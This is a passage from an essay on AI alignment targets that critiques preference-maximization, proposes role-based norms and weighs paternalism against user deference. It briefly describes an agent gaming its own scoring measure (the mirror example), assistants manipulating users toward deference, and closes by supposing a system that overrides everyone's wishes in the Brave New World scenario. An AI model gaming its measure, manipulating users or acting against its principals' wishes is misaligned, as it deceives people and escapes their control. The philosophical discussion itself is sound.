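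A system can also exploit flaws in the measure itself. Cannell notes that an agent scored on its control over what it sees could score highly by looking in a mirror, which would reflect everything it did. Scoring control over the world avoids this problem, but the system still relies on its own model of the world and of people. Heitzig and Potham worry about convenient inaccuracies in such models, especially in how they represent human behaviour. An assistant that overestimated what its user could do would count options he didn't actually have.

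### Norms for a role

Another response is to stop looking for a quantity to maximize. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize what they call the *preferentist* approach, a cluster of four ideas:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible.
- A rational agent maximizes expected utility, meaning the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is.
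- An AI system aligned with one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- One aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Against the first, they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a single number loses what those values mean. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, explains this loss using philosophers' distinction between thin words, such as "good", which only judge, and thick words, such as "cruel" or "honest", which also describe. A thumbs-up is a very thin judgment because it doesn't record whether the user found an answer honest or merely flattering. Li cites other researchers' warning that aligning AI with thin values could turn the results of manipulation and addiction into norms.

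Against the second, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't require maximizing expected utility, and that expected utility theory gives no guidance on which preferences are acceptable. Zinke's machine and the World State both exploit this gap. Against the third, they point out that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change or conflict across contexts.

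They propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose chatbot would aim to be a good assistant, while other systems would follow the norms of their own roles. People who disagree deeply about values might still agree on what a tutor or a news feed should do. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may emphasize care for the whole person and physicians may emphasize accurate diagnosis, though both accept the same principles of medical ethics. Averaging their preferences would blur this difference in emphasis.

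This also separates Bob's case from Diana's, which the scoring rules had to treat alike. His news feed and her AI trainer had different roles. People expect a trainer to push them when they are tired, but they don't open a news feed to have their view of the world replaced. Norms for each role could allow the trainer's influence and forbid the feed's without comparing the happiness of a person's old and new selves.

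But norms are only as good as the society that agrees on them. Huxley's Director fulfills the norms of his role very well, and if the World State invited everyone affected to negotiate the norms for hatcheries, Betas and Epsilons would sincerely approve them. Agreement therefore protects people only if they could have refused and knew what else was possible, so this approach still depends on authorship. Li adds that such participation needs supporting institutions and could worsen inequality where some groups lack them. If a company wrote its chatbot's norms by itself, it would have an obvious interest in choosing a role that involved frequent visits.

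The phrase "a good assistant" is also vague about the cases that matter here. Most people would agree that an assistant shouldn't lie, but they might disagree on whether it should mention that a user has talked to nobody else all week. The companion chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial broke no obvious rule about how a good companion behaves, but they left users sadder to say goodbye.

### Choosing to hand over the choice

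People often want to choose less. A patient may ask her doctor to decide, and a tired parent may be glad if a chatbot plans the week's dinners. A target that protects people's power to choose can easily allow this when they can take the decision back, because they keep their options. It has more trouble with choices that permanently remove options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and so has far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximized the family's options would discourage them from having the child, which hardly anyone would want.

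Heitzig and Potham's system would handle this better because it has a reason to obey. If it never carried out an irreversible order, the person could never achieve the goal behind it, and the score would fall. It would first ask for confirmation in case the order was a mistake. Suppose people slip 10% of the time and the delay from each extra step lowers the score by 1%. The person's score for getting what they want is about 0.89 if the system obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks once and slightly less if it asks twice, so it asks once and then does as it is told.

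Some people will find even that annoying. A woman might tell her assistant to make her decisions and never ask whether she is sure. Refusing her would be paternalism, since it overrides her wishes for her own good, and it is odd to defend someone's autonomy by ignoring what she says. The argument that her autonomy includes the right to defer is convincing if she came to this view by herself. It is less convincing if the assistant spent a year making deference easy and pleasant, because then its influence led her to permit that influence.

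An assistant usually can't know which of these happened, but it can choose measures that would burden her little if she really means it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users occasionally, as people do in their relationships. Following her instructions but raising the subject twice a year would respect her wishes nearly as well as never mentioning it, and would make it easy for her to change her mind. Refusing to decide anything for her would be much harder to justify. By the same reasoning, it would make sense to offer a Delta treatment for her fear of books and accept her answer if she says no.

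This restraint would not help most of the World State's adults, who would say at every check-in that they were happy. But paternalism means overriding someone's wishes, and the infant Deltas have no opinion about books. Someone has to raise them one way or another. A system that protected their power to choose would have a reason to cancel the sirens and electric shocks, even if no one in the World State wanted it to.
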